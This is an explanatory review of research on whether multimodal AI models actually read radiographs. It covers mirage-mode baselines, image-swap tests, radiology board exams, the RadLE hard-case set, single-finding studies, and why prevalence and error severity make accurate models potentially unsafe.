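Benchmark designers often look for questions that can be answered without the image by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. Asadi and colleagues found that this method may catch too few of them. They gave GPT-5.1 the same questions without images in two ways. In "guess mode", the prompt said that the image had been removed and asked for a best guess. In "mirage mode", the prompt didn't mention that the image was missing. Accuracy was mostly higher in mirage mode. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of university-level questions, GPT-5.1 did better in mirage mode in 23 of 30 subjects and worse in 5.

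They suggest that the model draws on hidden patterns in a benchmark when it behaves as though it has the image, but reasons more cautiously when asked to guess. They call this a hypothesis, and they didn't examine the model's internal workings. Naming the benchmark in the prompt also raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images, which fits this explanation. However, an instruction to guess may simply lead a model to put less work into the answer. Whatever the cause, a text-only baseline measured by asking the model to guess may be too low, which would make the images appear to contribute more than they do.

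### Removing the questions that text can answer

Asadi and colleagues' remedy, B-Clean, takes an existing benchmark and removes the questions that don't need the image:

1. Run every model in the comparison on all the questions without images, in mirage mode.
2. Remove each question that at least one model got right.
3. If the benchmark has training data, train a text-only model on it and on the removed questions, then remove whatever that model can answer as well. This step is optional.
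4. Test all the models with images on the questions that remain.

They applied it without the optional step to three benchmarks, and about three-quarters of the questions disappeared from each:

| Benchmark | Questions left | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro (university subjects) | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0%, 67.1% | 68.0%, 68.2% | 81.0%, 72.8% |
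| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5%, 41.1% | 65.9%, 39.1% | 77.8%, 52.3% |
| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5%, 15.4% | 63.5%, 22.1% | 68.8%, 23.2% |

The scores after cleaning are hard to interpret on their own. MicroVQA has five options per question, so random guessing would score about 20%, but GPT-5.1 scored 15.4%. Cleaning removes questions the model answered correctly without the images, whether by luck or because the wording gave the answer away, and keeps those where the wording points to a wrong option. A model that ignored the images and repeated its text-only answers would therefore score zero on the remaining questions. The fall from 61.5% to 15.4% makes the model seem to get less from the images than it does.

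Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores can only be used to compare the models included in the cleaning. A new model would have an unfair advantage because nobody has removed the questions it can answer from the text alone, so anyone who adds a model has to choose the questions again. None of the three cleaned benchmarks is specific to radiographs, so the table is weak evidence of which model reads X-rays best.

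### Swapping one patient's X-ray for another's

A more direct test is to keep the question the same and change the image. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, using 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays from a Boston hospital's public collection. For 452 questions, a radiologist had marked where the finding was, so the right answer was always "yes". Another 1,400 were about findings that were present in 650 cases and absent in 750. The remaining 696 were on whether a sentence from a report, usually with a deliberate error, described the image.

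The eight systems were all open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Five were multimodal models. Two language models received only the question, and a classifier built on an image encoder called RAD-DINO received only the image. For each question about a finding, the team made two swaps. A same-label swap replaced the X-ray with another patient's that had the same answer, and an opposite-label swap replaced it with one that had the opposite answer. Three rates summarise what happened to the answers that were correct on the original image:

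- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share that stayed the same after a same-label swap.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share that changed after an opposite-label swap.
- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is OFR − (100 − UAR), which is how often the answer changed when it should have, minus how often it changed when it shouldn't have.

A model that always answers "yes" has a UAR of 100 and an OFR of 0, so its SSP is 0. Tossing a coin gives 50 on both, so its SSP is also 0. A perfect reader scores 100 on all three. An SSP clearly above zero therefore requires information from the image, however predictable the questions are.

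For Gemma-4-26B, a general-purpose model from Google, the UAR was 77.7 and the OFR was 53.6. Its answers changed in 100 − 77.7 = 22.3% of same-label swaps, so the SSP should be 53.6 − 22.3 = 31.3. The paper reports 30.9 because the model declined to answer a few questions, so the three scores are based on different numbers of answers (1,189 for the UAR, 1,200 for the OFR and 1,180 for the SSP).

| System | Input | Accuracy | UAR | OFR | SSP |
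|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | Image and question | 68.8% | 77.7 | 53.6 | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Image and question | 65.0% | 74.3 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | Image and question | 58.2% | 76.1 | 53.5 | 29.6 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | Image and question | 47.9% | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | Image and question | 46.6% | 86.4 | 15.0 | 1.4 |
| MedGemma-27B-text | Question only | 55.3% | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
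| DeepSeek-R1-7B | Question only | 40.7% | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| RAD-DINO classifier | Image only | 72.2% | 82.3 | 59.5 | 41.8 |

LLaVA-Med, a model with medical training, answered "yes" to every question regardless of the image. Mistral's answers changed about as often when the label stayed the same as when the label changed. Gemma, Qwen and MedGemma-1.5 clearly used the image. All the systems fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions from a different hospital's collection.

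Accuracy would not have revealed these groups. MedGemma-27B-text, which received no images, beat both LLaVA-Med and Mistral overall. It scored 91.8% on the 452 questions where the finding was always present, ahead of Gemma, because it answered "yes" to nearly every question. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared balanced accuracy on only the questions that need the image, Gemma scored 10.4 points higher than MedGemma-27B-text.

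The paper stresses that even the models that use the image kept about half of their correct answers after an opposite-label swap. A system can look at the new X-ray and still keep its answer, either because it misreads the X-ray or because the label, which software extracted from a report, is wrong. The RAD-DINO classifier uses only the image and still kept 40.5% of its correct answers, so the swap result doesn't show that the other models ignored the image half the time. Gemma kept 46.4%, which is only slightly worse than RAD-DINO.

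A positive SSP also doesn't prove that a model detected the disease itself. Patients with fluid in the lungs are more likely to have tubes and to have had a portable X-ray in bed, and a model might be responding to those instead. When the team kept only the swaps in which all the X-rays had the same view, the SSPs of the systems that used the image, including the classifier, ranged from 16.1 to 33.5, so the view explains at most part of the effect. Image use also varied between findings. The same systems changed 67% to 92% of their correct answers about pneumonia and consolidation after an opposite-label swap, but three of the four changed less than 6% of those about atelectasis (partly collapsed lung).

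To check whether the models relied on the right part of the image, Lotfinia and colleagues blacked out the area the radiologist had marked. This changed 29.8% of Gemma's correct answers, whereas a black rectangle of the same size in a distant corner changed 3.0%. The marked area clearly mattered, but it is hard to say how large the effect should be. Two radiologists who read masked images changed only 38.4% and 13.3% of their own correct answers, presumably because the rest of an X-ray often contains evidence too. The marked areas were also imprecise. Two radiologists reviewed 120 of them and judged that 58 and 47, respectively, covered the finding's main location.

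Swapping images also avoids a problem with removing them. When the team replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat, the three multimodal models that use X-rays said "no" whenever they answered a question about a finding, so their accuracy depended on how often "no" was right. Gemma usually replied that it couldn't answer because there was no chest, and it declined all the questions about findings when it had no image. The mirage effect is therefore not universal, at least for short yes-or-no questions.

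In the reader study, two radiologists answered 200 of the questions, half with the finding present and half without. They scored 86.0% and 82.0%, while the systems scored between 50.0% and 73.0%. The systems were at a disadvantage because their images were 224 × 224 pixels, while the radiologists' were 512 × 512. Three radiologists also read a separate set of 80 cases of varying difficulty, all with the finding present. They scored between 58.8% and 81.3%, but LLaVA-Med scored 100% by answering "yes" every time.

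### Japan's radiology board examination

Scores on Japan's board examination in diagnostic radiology can show how much images have helped successive models. Only members of the Japan Radiological Society can download the questions, so they are less likely to be in training data than public benchmark questions. *Assessing accuracy and legitimacy of multimodal large language models* (Hirano, Miki and colleagues, 2025) used 233 questions from three years of the exam. *AI achieves board-level performance on the Japan diagnostic radiology board examination* (Miki, Hirano and colleagues, 2026) added the 2025 exam, for a total of 327 questions.

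| Model | First released | Questions | Text only | With images | Gain larger than chance would explain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | November 2023 | 233 | 44% | 42% | No |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 233 | 48% | 52% | No |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 233 | 57% | 55% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | 233 | 59% | 70% | Yes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 233 | 67% | 72% | No |
| GPT-5.1 | November 2025 | 327 | 72% | 75% | No |
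| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 327 | 74% | 85% | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 327 | 70% | 77% | Yes |

OpenAI's o3 had the highest score in the earlier study, but most of that score came from medical knowledge and the question text. Its gain of 12 questions from the images might be real, because a test of this size can easily miss an improvement of five points. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored slightly lower than o3 but gained far more from the images, so someone choosing a model to read images might reasonably prefer Gemini.

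The text-only prompt told the models that they would get no images. This is close to what Asadi and colleagues call guess mode, so the text-only scores may be too low and the gains from images too large. Miki and colleagues avoided this problem in another test, which paired each of the 94 usable questions from 2025 with the images from a different question. Gemini 3 Pro got 83 right with the correct images, 72 with none and 65 with the wrong ones. If it had ignored the images, the wrong ones would have made no difference. GPT-5.1 got 75, 73 and 69, and Claude Opus 4.5 got 75, 76 and 71. Chance could explain the small differences for these two models.

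Gemini 3 Pro's results also show why a high mirage score is weak evidence that a model can't read images. Its text-only score on the 327 questions was 87% of its score with images, above the average that Asadi and colleagues found, yet the model clearly benefited from the images.

This is good evidence that some general-purpose models can use medical images, but very limited evidence about radiographs. Most of the exam's images are CT and MRI scans, and only 13 of the 233 questions in the earlier study included an X-ray. On those 13, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 11 right with images and 9 without, and o3 got 11 right with images and 10 without.

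### When the accompanying text is wrong

Radiologists read an X-ray together with the reason for the examination and earlier reports, and a patient may type in what a doctor suspects. A model that uses the image when it has nothing else may still ignore it when the text points the other way. Restrepo, Ktena and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models*, tested this with 1,000 chest X-rays, half of them normal and half showing one of five conditions. They asked eight models whether each X-ray was abnormal and varied what came with it. For the two leading commercial models, the accuracy was:

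| What the model received | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| The X-ray and the patient's own text | 83% | 83% |
| The text alone | 83% | 83% |
| The X-ray alone | 67% | 68% |
| The X-ray, with text from a patient with the opposite diagnosis | 18% | 17% |
| The text, with an X-ray from a patient with the opposite diagnosis | 82% | 82% |

In the last row, the "correct" answer is still the original patient's, so 82% means the models followed the text and disregarded the new X-ray. Restrepo and colleagues conclude that text overrides images.

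Relying on the text was partly reasonable, since it was right more often than the models' own readings of the images. The text may also have contained the answer, because the labels came from radiology reports and the paper describes the accompanying text sometimes as a report and sometimes as clinical history. A doctor writes the history before anyone has read the X-ray, but the findings in a report are the source of the label. In *Prospective Clinical Indication, Post-Hoc Report Leakage, and Fusion Design* (2026), software given only the text of full chest X-ray reports predicted labels taken from those reports with an AUC of 0.979. Agreement with such labels is therefore a poor measure of image reading when the model also has the report.

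Models may have good reasons to trust the text, but Restrepo and colleagues also found that telling them to give the image priority over the report made no meaningful difference. A clinician who wants an independent opinion on an X-ray would do better to leave the old report out than to attach it and tell the model to disregard it.

Irrelevant text reduced the strongest models' accuracy much less. When the researchers added five reports that were unrelated to the current X-ray or contradicted it, such as reports on a knee X-ray or a brain MRI, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 86% to 84% and Gemini 3 Pro's from 86% to 85%. The accuracy of LLaVA 1.5, a much older open model, fell from 79% to 66%.

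*MC-CXR*, the benchmark that deliberately includes misleading information, covers newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each of its 240 cases has one correct finding out of 12 options. The researchers added a preliminary note suggesting a different finding to the cases that a model got right from the image alone. On average across ten models, 78.1% of the correct answers became wrong, and 85.3% of the new answers matched the note's finding. When the researchers instead added an earlier X-ray from another patient, 35.7% of the correct answers changed, but only 18.0% of the new answers matched the finding in that X-ray.

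From the image alone, GPT-5.5 got only 30.4% of the cases right and Claude Opus 4.7 only 21.2%, compared with 8.3% for random guessing. Some of the correct answers that later changed must have been lucky guesses. If GPT-5.5 guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the finding, about 15 of its 73 correct answers were luck. Its accuracy rose to 70.8% with a note that gave the right finding and fell to 10.8% with a misleading note, so both kinds of note affected its answers far more than the X-ray did. In a small pilot, warning GPT-5.5 about possible conflicts in the prompt reduced the number of changed answers. This is more encouraging than Restrepo and colleagues' result, but the model and prompt were different.

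### Testing the models people use now

None of these studies includes the leading models at the end of 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4. They don't include any version of Grok either, although Elon Musk has encouraged people to upload their X-rays to it. Lotfinia and colleagues left out all closed models because part of their study needed the probabilities behind each answer, which companies don't always provide. But the swaps need only the answers, so anyone who can send a closed model a few thousand questions could run that test.

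There is indirect evidence that earlier closed models use radiographs. If a test asks the same question about equal numbers of healthy and diseased patients, the wording gives no clue to the answer, so a model that ignores the image will get about half right. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 67% and 68% from the X-ray alone on Restrepo and colleagues' balanced set. Haupt and colleagues' tests had the same design, so Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced accuracy of 60.7% for fluid in the lungs also required some use of the image. Newer models may well do better, but a high score on a benchmark like ReXVQA can't show that they do.

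A swap test can be small. With 200 correct answers, a model like Gemma-4-26B would have an SSP of about 31, give or take 9 points, which is easily enough to distinguish it from a model that ignores the image. RSNA's chest X-ray set could provide the cases even though it contains no normal studies, because a patient with an enlarged heart but no fluid around the lungs can serve as the negative case for a question about fluid.

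Supporters of filtering could then reject any model with an SSP near zero, whatever its accuracy. A clearly positive SSP is a much weaker reason to accept a model, because in Lotfinia and colleagues' reader study, the systems that used the image still reported the finding in 40% to 49% of the patients who didn't have it.

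## How models compare with radiologists, and how the choice of cases changes the result

A model can use the image and still misread it. The comparison between models and radiologists is hard to sum up in one number because results depend heavily on which cases testers choose and how they ask the question. For example, Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% on one set of radiology images and 86% on another within about ten weeks.

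### Fifty hard cases

Datta and colleagues tested models and radiologists on the same 50 difficult cases, a set called RadLE. Radiologists and trainees at several institutions sent in cases, and two board-certified radiologists picked 24 CT scans, 13 MRI scans and 13 radiographs. The two looked for complex cases of a kind both had seen in the past five years, each with only one plausible diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone.

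Four board-certified radiologists, four trainees and five models each gave one diagnosis per case, without the patient's history. Testers prompted the models to write only the most specific diagnosis, with no explanation or expression of doubt. They ran each model three times in the reasoning mode of its consumer app between 4 and 12 August 2025. Blinded experts gave one point for an exact match and half a point for a partly correct answer.

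| Reader | All 50 cases | The 13 radiographs |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% (75–90%) | 89% (67–99%) |
| Trainees | 45% (39–52%) | 53% (29–77%) |
| GPT-5 | 30% (20–42%) | 31% (14–52%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% (19–39%) | 22% (8–41%) |
| o3 | 23% (14–33%) | 22% (8–41%) |
| Grok-4 | 12% (6–19%) | 8% (1–22%) |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% (0–3%) | 3% (0–12%) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals, which show roughly how far a score might move with a different set of similar cases. They are very wide for the radiographs. The radiologists' range starts at 67% and GPT-5's stops at 52%, so luck with the cases is unlikely to explain the gap between them. But GPT-5's range overlaps heavily with the trainees', and its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro is about one case. Testers would need around 320 radiographs to measure a score near 30% to within 5 points either way. They would also need more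 people, since four other radiologists might have done noticeably better or worse.

Raising GPT-5's reasoning setting made almost no difference to its score. Through the developer interface, it scored 25% at the lowest setting and 26% at the highest, which took six times as long.

The models' scores also varied between runs. Agreement between runs averaged 0.64 for GPT-5 and 0.41 for Grok-4, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. These figures compare the marks, not the diagnoses, so a model that gave three different wrong answers to the same scan counts as perfectly consistent on it. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged −0.01, which Datta and colleagues call poor, but the statistic means little for a model that got almost nothing right. Two runs that each scored half a point, on different cases, would have the same mark on 48 of the 50 cases but an agreement score of −0.02.

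### How GPT-5 went wrong

Datta and colleagues also examined the reasoning the models displayed before answering, and sorted the mistakes into types. In a perceptual error, the model misses a finding, invents one or puts it in the wrong place. In an interpretive error, it describes the finding correctly but draws the wrong conclusion, or stops looking too early. In a communication error, its final answer contradicts its description. They also list four biases that may contribute to these errors, such as sticking to a first guess.

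GPT-5 made an interpretive error on a shoulder injury in which the collarbone had come away from the shoulder blade. It described the collarbone as too high but diagnosed a dislocated shoulder, which is a different injury. It made a communication error on a chest X-ray when it described overinflated lungs, a flattened diaphragm and a narrow heart but called the X-ray normal. A clinician who read the description as well as the diagnosis might have caught either mistake, but couldn't catch a missed finding this way because the description wouldn't mention it.

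Datta and colleagues think missed findings are especially common, but they don't publish counts for any type of error. They present the error patterns as tendencies, not established mechanisms. The reasoning a model displays also may not be how it reached its answer.

### Three months later

In *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (20 November 2025), Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 cases with the same prompt. It scored 51% in a single run through Google's web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through the developer interface (26, 29.5 and 30 points out of 50). Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 29% in August. Gemini 3 Pro correctly diagnosed a case of appendicitis that GPT-5 had mistaken for a different bowel problem.

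Gemini 3 Pro may not have surpassed the trainees, because their reported overall score of 45% doesn't match their scores for each type of scan. The original paper gives the trainees 57% on CT, 58% on MRI and 53% on radiographs, which works out at 56% overall. The radiologists' scores work out at 87% instead of the reported 83%, while the models' scores are consistent.

If the 56% figure is right, Gemini 3 Pro performed about as well as the four trainees. Either way, it improved substantially on the previous Gemini.

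Newer models don't always read images better. On a successor set of 200 cases, Gemini 3 Pro still had the highest raw accuracy of 16 models, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. Its accuracy was close to that of the human experts and higher than that of the newer Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol Pro.

### Single findings on radiographs

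RadLE can't show how models handle the findings hospitals look for every day. Three studies from 2026 tested models on single tasks, using thousands of radiographs. Researchers at İzmir City Hospital in Turkey took part in all three, so the studies aren't fully independent.

A pneumothorax is air around the lung, which can make the lung collapse. *Large-scale evaluation of multimodal large language models for pneumothorax detection* (2026) covers 10,675 chest X-rays from a public collection. Radiologists had outlined a pneumothorax in 22.3% of them. GPT-4o, Gemini 2 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet each answered 1 or 0 for whether a pneumothorax was present. Their specificity was above 90%, but their sensitivity was only 16% to 36% across the different sizes of pneumothorax. Gemini had the best accuracy at 79%, one point higher than a program that always answered "absent" would have scored.

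These weren't the strongest models available when the team ran the tests in October and November 2025. GPT-4o was well over a year old, and GPT-5 was already out. The same paper cites an earlier study in which ChatGPT had a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 89% for pneumothorax in 200 patients. Different images or prompts could explain why the two studies' results differ, so neither result is a fixed property of the model.

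*Performance of multimodal large language models for the detection and characterization* (2026) drew 3,746 radiographs from a public collection on bone tumours. It used 100 to refine the prompt and analysed the other 3,646, half of which showed a tumour. The reference standard was a tissue diagnosis or a consensus of expert radiologists. Each model received one image with the patient's age and sex, and had to decide whether there was a lesion and, if so, whether it was malignant.

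| Model | Sensitivity for any lesion | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Malignant tumours labelled malignant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 68.9% | 91.6% | 80% | 28.9% |
| MedGemma 4B | 82.3% | 53.3% | 68% | 11.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 97.2% | 20.1% | 59% | 71.1% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 62.0% | 53.3% | 58% | 2.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 3.8% | 51% | 85.1% |

Claude had very high sensitivity, but it reported a lesion in nearly everyone. Its sensitivity for malignant tumours was also high, but it overcalled those too, and only about 11% of the tumours it called malignant were malignant. For GPT-5.2 that share was about 69%, but it recognised only 66 of the 228 malignant tumours. GPT-5.2 was also the only recent flagship tested, as Google and Anthropic both had stronger models than the ones included. No radiologists read the images for comparison.

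Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi (2026), in *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment*, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on tubes and lines in 4,813 chest X-rays, using radiologists' labels as the reference standard. Gemini detected breathing tubes fairly well, with a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 89%. Sensitivity and specificity were 53% and 82% for GPT-4o, and 58% and 91% for Claude.

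Doctors also need to know whether the tube is in the right place, because a misplaced one can be life-threatening. The models were close to guessing when judging placement, with balanced accuracies between 41% and 53%. Claude missed all 10 misplaced breathing tubes and all 38 misplaced feeding tubes.

Two radiologists then read 377 of the images, selected to include extra misplaced tubes. They used laptops without zoom or contrast controls, so they worked from roughly the same images the models received. They did better than every model on every task, and 33 of the 42 differences were statistically significant. For breathing tubes, both had a balanced accuracy of 97%, compared with 84% for Gemini, the best model. Both radiologists co-wrote the paper, but they didn't see the labels or the models' answers while reading. Some tasks were hard for the radiologists too, and their agreement on misplaced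 feeding tubes was only 0.29.

The gap was smaller on panoramic dental X-rays. Çapar and colleagues checked the readings against CT and report that two specialist radiologists had sensitivities of 89.5% and 91.6% for incidental findings, while three general-purpose models ranged from 75.1% to 83.1%. For high-risk findings, the models' sensitivities fell to between 62.9% and 78.0%, while the specialists' were above 90%.

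### The newest models

Results for the models of late 2026 are only starting to appear, and they are patchy. In *The Value of System 1 Models in Medicine* (2026), GPT-6 Luna Decisions scored 0.95 out of 1 for pneumonia in children, 0.73 for chest X-ray findings and 0.65 for the position of lines and tubes, compared with 0.81 for another system, Jev 1.14, on lines and tubes. *Hard Vision, Easy Vision* (2026) rates GPT-6 Astra's understanding of medical images as strong, but dedicated models were still clearly better at marking where a structure is on a flat image.

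Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, tested seven consumer products on 32 real cases, 25 of them with X-rays alone. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol passed 5 cases, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash passed 7, and the best two products passed 8. Thirty-two cases are too few to separate the best from the worst. All seven products failed the same 11 cases, so a patient who asks a second chatbot may get the same mistake again.

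These scores don't show that the models are worse than doctors, because no doctors took the test and every case contained something that the clinicians expected to cause a model to make mistakes. Many of the questions also asked for a treatment plan, so a model could read the X-ray correctly and still fail. The paper describes the material as what a surgical trainee should be able to handle, but there are no trainees' scores to confirm this.

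A specialised model gives some idea of what a radiograph can reveal to software. *MSK-LLaVA* (2026) describes a model that writes reports on bone and joint X-rays. On its developers' own test set it found 30 of 35 fractures and raised 5 false alarms among 65 cases without one. On outside data it found 45 of 47, with 5 false alarms among 69. The paper compares it with other models, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8, using the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value:

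F1 = 2 × sensitivity × PPV / (sensitivity + PPV)

On the first test set, MSK-LLaVA scored 0.86. The other models scored between 0.24 and 0.48, less than the 0.52 a program would have scored by answering "fracture" for everyone. Because MSK-LLaVA did well on the same images, the weak results come from the other models and not from poor images. The comparison doesn't include the leading commercial models.

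Nobody appears to have published a comparison between radiologists and GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 or Gemini 4 on ordinary radiographs, partly because journals publish slowly. *Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models*, published in January 2026, reports results from June 2024. Gemini improved so much in three months that results this old may understate what current models can do.

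### Why the figures differ so much

Spectrum bias is the distortion caused by test cases that are easier, harder or more often abnormal than those in practice. Datta and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases. *Limitations in Chest X-Ray Interpretation by Vision-Capable Large Language Models* instead used 247 typical chest X-rays. The two lung specialists who chose them excluded any image that either had the slightest doubt about.

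GPT-4o gave a fully correct answer for only 56 of the 247 X-rays, even though easy cases should have raised the scores. It was right on all 30 normal X-rays but only 26 of the 217 abnormal ones, or 12%. The prompt was just "Please describe the image", which may have lowered its score.

Cases that are hard for a person may also be easy for a model. *A Bilingual Benchmark for Evaluating Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) compares 360 published teaching cases with 360 routine cases from a Chinese hospital, mostly involving CT or MRI. On the teaching cases, nine of ten models did better on rare diseases than on common ones. Textbooks and case reports cover many rare diseases, and the models may have seen some of these cases in training. On a scale from 0 to 3, OpenAI's o3 scored 1.14 on the teaching cases and 0.79 on the routine ones, though some Chinese models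 did better on the routine cases. A set like RadLE may therefore be less of a worst case for models than for radiologists.

The choice of *healthy* cases also matters. In the study by Güzel and colleagues, the models' specificity for central lines, which are tubes in a large vein, was 9% to 28% on the first set of patients and 64% to 70% on a Spanish collection. They attribute the low figures to the fact that 98% of patients in the first set had a central line, but this can't be the direct cause, because specificity is calculated only from patients without one. There were 106 patients without a central line in that set, and 103 of them had some other tube that a model could mistake for one. The Spanish sample included many people with no tubes, which probably made the task easier.

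The form of the question can change a score as much as the choice of cases can. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Fine-Grained Image-Interpretation Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 198 multiple-choice questions with images, taken from Chinese qualification exams and public teaching sites. Gemini 3 Pro got 85.9% right and GPT-5.2 got 71.7%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 51% to 57% on RadLE, where it had to name the diagnosis itself. The answer options can't explain the whole difference, because the exam questions also came with text and were probably easier.

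ClinEdge isolates the effect of question format better, since six of its cases appear both as multiple choice and as free-answer questions. The two formats gave different pass-or-fail results in 16 of 42 pairs of answers. Ten passed only as free answers and six only as multiple choice, so neither format was clearly easier. Some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs. Prompt wording matters too. Güzel and colleagues tried three prompts on 103 images, and GPT-4o's sensitivity for feeding tubes ranged from 24% to 85%.

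Most of these tests also leave out the history, earlier X-rays and second view that radiologists normally have. RadLE's radiologists didn't have them either, so their 83% score probably understates how well they would do at work. An accurate history may help the models too. Tests on single images without a history are therefore a fair comparison of how well models and radiologists interpret those images, but a poor guide to the gap between them in a hospital.

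Labels can hide part of the gap. The public collection that Haupt and colleagues used, CheXpert, has labels that software extracted mostly from written reports. If a reader is right with probability *a* on a yes-or-no question, and a share *e* of the labels are wrong at random, the measured accuracy is:

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

If 10% of labels are wrong at random, a reader who is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and one who is right 75% of the time scores 70%, so a true gap of 20 points shrinks to 16. But real label errors aren't random. A radiologist may miss the same faint findings as the colleague who wrote the original report, and be marked correct.

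### From test scores to ordinary practice

RadLE's scores, 83% for radiologists and 30% for GPT-5, are a poor guide to how many mistakes GPT-5 would make in a normal week, because the total depends mostly on the cases that RadLE leaves out. Suppose 5% of a hospital's X-rays are as hard as RadLE's cases. In 1,000 X-rays, GPT-5 would make about 27 more mistakes than the radiologists on those 50. On the other 950, it might do equally well, or it might be 10 points less accurate and make another 95 mistakes.

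Sensitivity and specificity are more useful, because they can be combined with the share of patients a hospital expects to be ill. In the bone tumour set, about 89% of GPT-5.2's positive calls were correct. If 1 in 100 patients had a tumour, the model would find about 7 of the 10 tumours in 1,000 X-rays and raise about 83 false alarms, so only 8% of its positive calls would be correct. The share may be even lower in practice, because the people without tumours in the test set had normal bones, whereas many patients in an emergency department have fractures or arthritis that a model could mistake for a tumour.

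Subgroup results can sometimes show that a model is unsuitable for a use, whatever the mix of patients. No model in the pneumothorax study found more than 36% of even the large pneumothoraxes, so a hospital that saw only large ones would still expect those versions to miss about two-thirds of them. Supporters of filtering can therefore reject using those versions to rule out pneumothorax, but they can't reject GPT-6.2 Astra on that evidence.

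A better estimate would come from consecutive X-rays at an ordinary hospital, with the usual patient history and earlier images. A current model and radiologists who didn't write the original reports would read the X-rays separately. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, testers would need X-rays from about 5,000 patients to collect 100 cases, and even then a measured sensitivity of 80% would be uncertain by 8 percentage points either way.

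## Why an accurate model can still be unsafe

A model's benchmark accuracy doesn't reflect how common the disease is in practice, how the model's errors would affect patients or how certain the model sounded. A model could therefore match radiologists on accuracy and still be more dangerous to rely on.

### Rare diseases and false alarms

Suppose a model with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity reads 10,000 radiographs. The disease might be present in half the patients in a benchmark but in 1% of those in a clinic.

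| | Half have the disease | 1% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| True alarms | 4,500 | 90 |
| False alarms | 500 | 990 |
| Missed cases | 500 | 10 |
| Healthy patients called healthy | 4,500 | 8,910 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 90% | 8.3% |

The model is equally accurate in both groups, but nine in ten positive readings are correct in the benchmark, compared with only one in twelve in the clinic.

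If *p* is the share of patients who have the disease, the positive predictive value is:

*p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

When a disease is rare, a model's positive predictive value depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity, because false alarms come from the much larger healthy group. Raising the model's sensitivity to 100% would increase its predictive value only from 8.3% to 9.2%. For half of its alarms to be correct, it would need a specificity of about 99.1%.

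Even software built to read X-rays can raise many false alarms. SciTechDaily describes a study of AI tools on real patients' chest X-rays. When the tools reported a pneumothorax, they were right 56% to 86% of the time, compared with 96% for radiologists. For airspace disease, which includes pneumonia, the tools were right only 40% to 50% of the time. "You cannot have an AI system working on its own at that rate," said Plesner, one of the researchers. The patients were elderly and hard to diagnose, so the tools might raise fewer false alarms among younger people. But younger people also have less disease, which would lower the share of positive findings that are correct.

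Doctors often overestimate how likely a disease is after a positive test. AuntMinnie's *Health practitioners overestimate likelihood of disease, study says* reports a survey that asked clinicians to estimate this likelihood. Attending physicians, the most senior group, put the chance of pneumonia after a positive X-ray at 95%, but the research literature suggested 46% to 65%. They put the chance of breast cancer after a positive mammogram at 50%, but the correct range was 3% to 9%. A patient at home who gets a positive reading from a chatbot will probably not estimate the likelihood any better.

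A low predictive value doesn't always make a model harmful. In the clinic above, there are 11 false alarms for every true one, so acting on the alarms does more good than harm if the benefit of acting on a true alarm is more than 11 times the harm of acting on a false one. That could easily be the case if the response is a second X-ray, but it is very unlikely if the response is putting a drain into someone's chest.

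### When one mistake is much worse than another

A benchmark that counts errors gives the same weight to missing a tension pneumothorax as to missing an old rib fracture. In a tension pneumothorax, air trapped around the lung builds up pressure until the heart can no longer pump properly, and the patient can die within minutes. An old rib fracture has usually healed and needs no treatment.

Suppose 1,000 X-rays include 10 tension pneumothoraxes and 100 old rib fractures, and two models raise equally few false alarms:

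| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed tension pneumothoraxes | 1 | 5 |
| Missed old rib fractures | 40 | 10 |
| Total misses | 41 | 15 |

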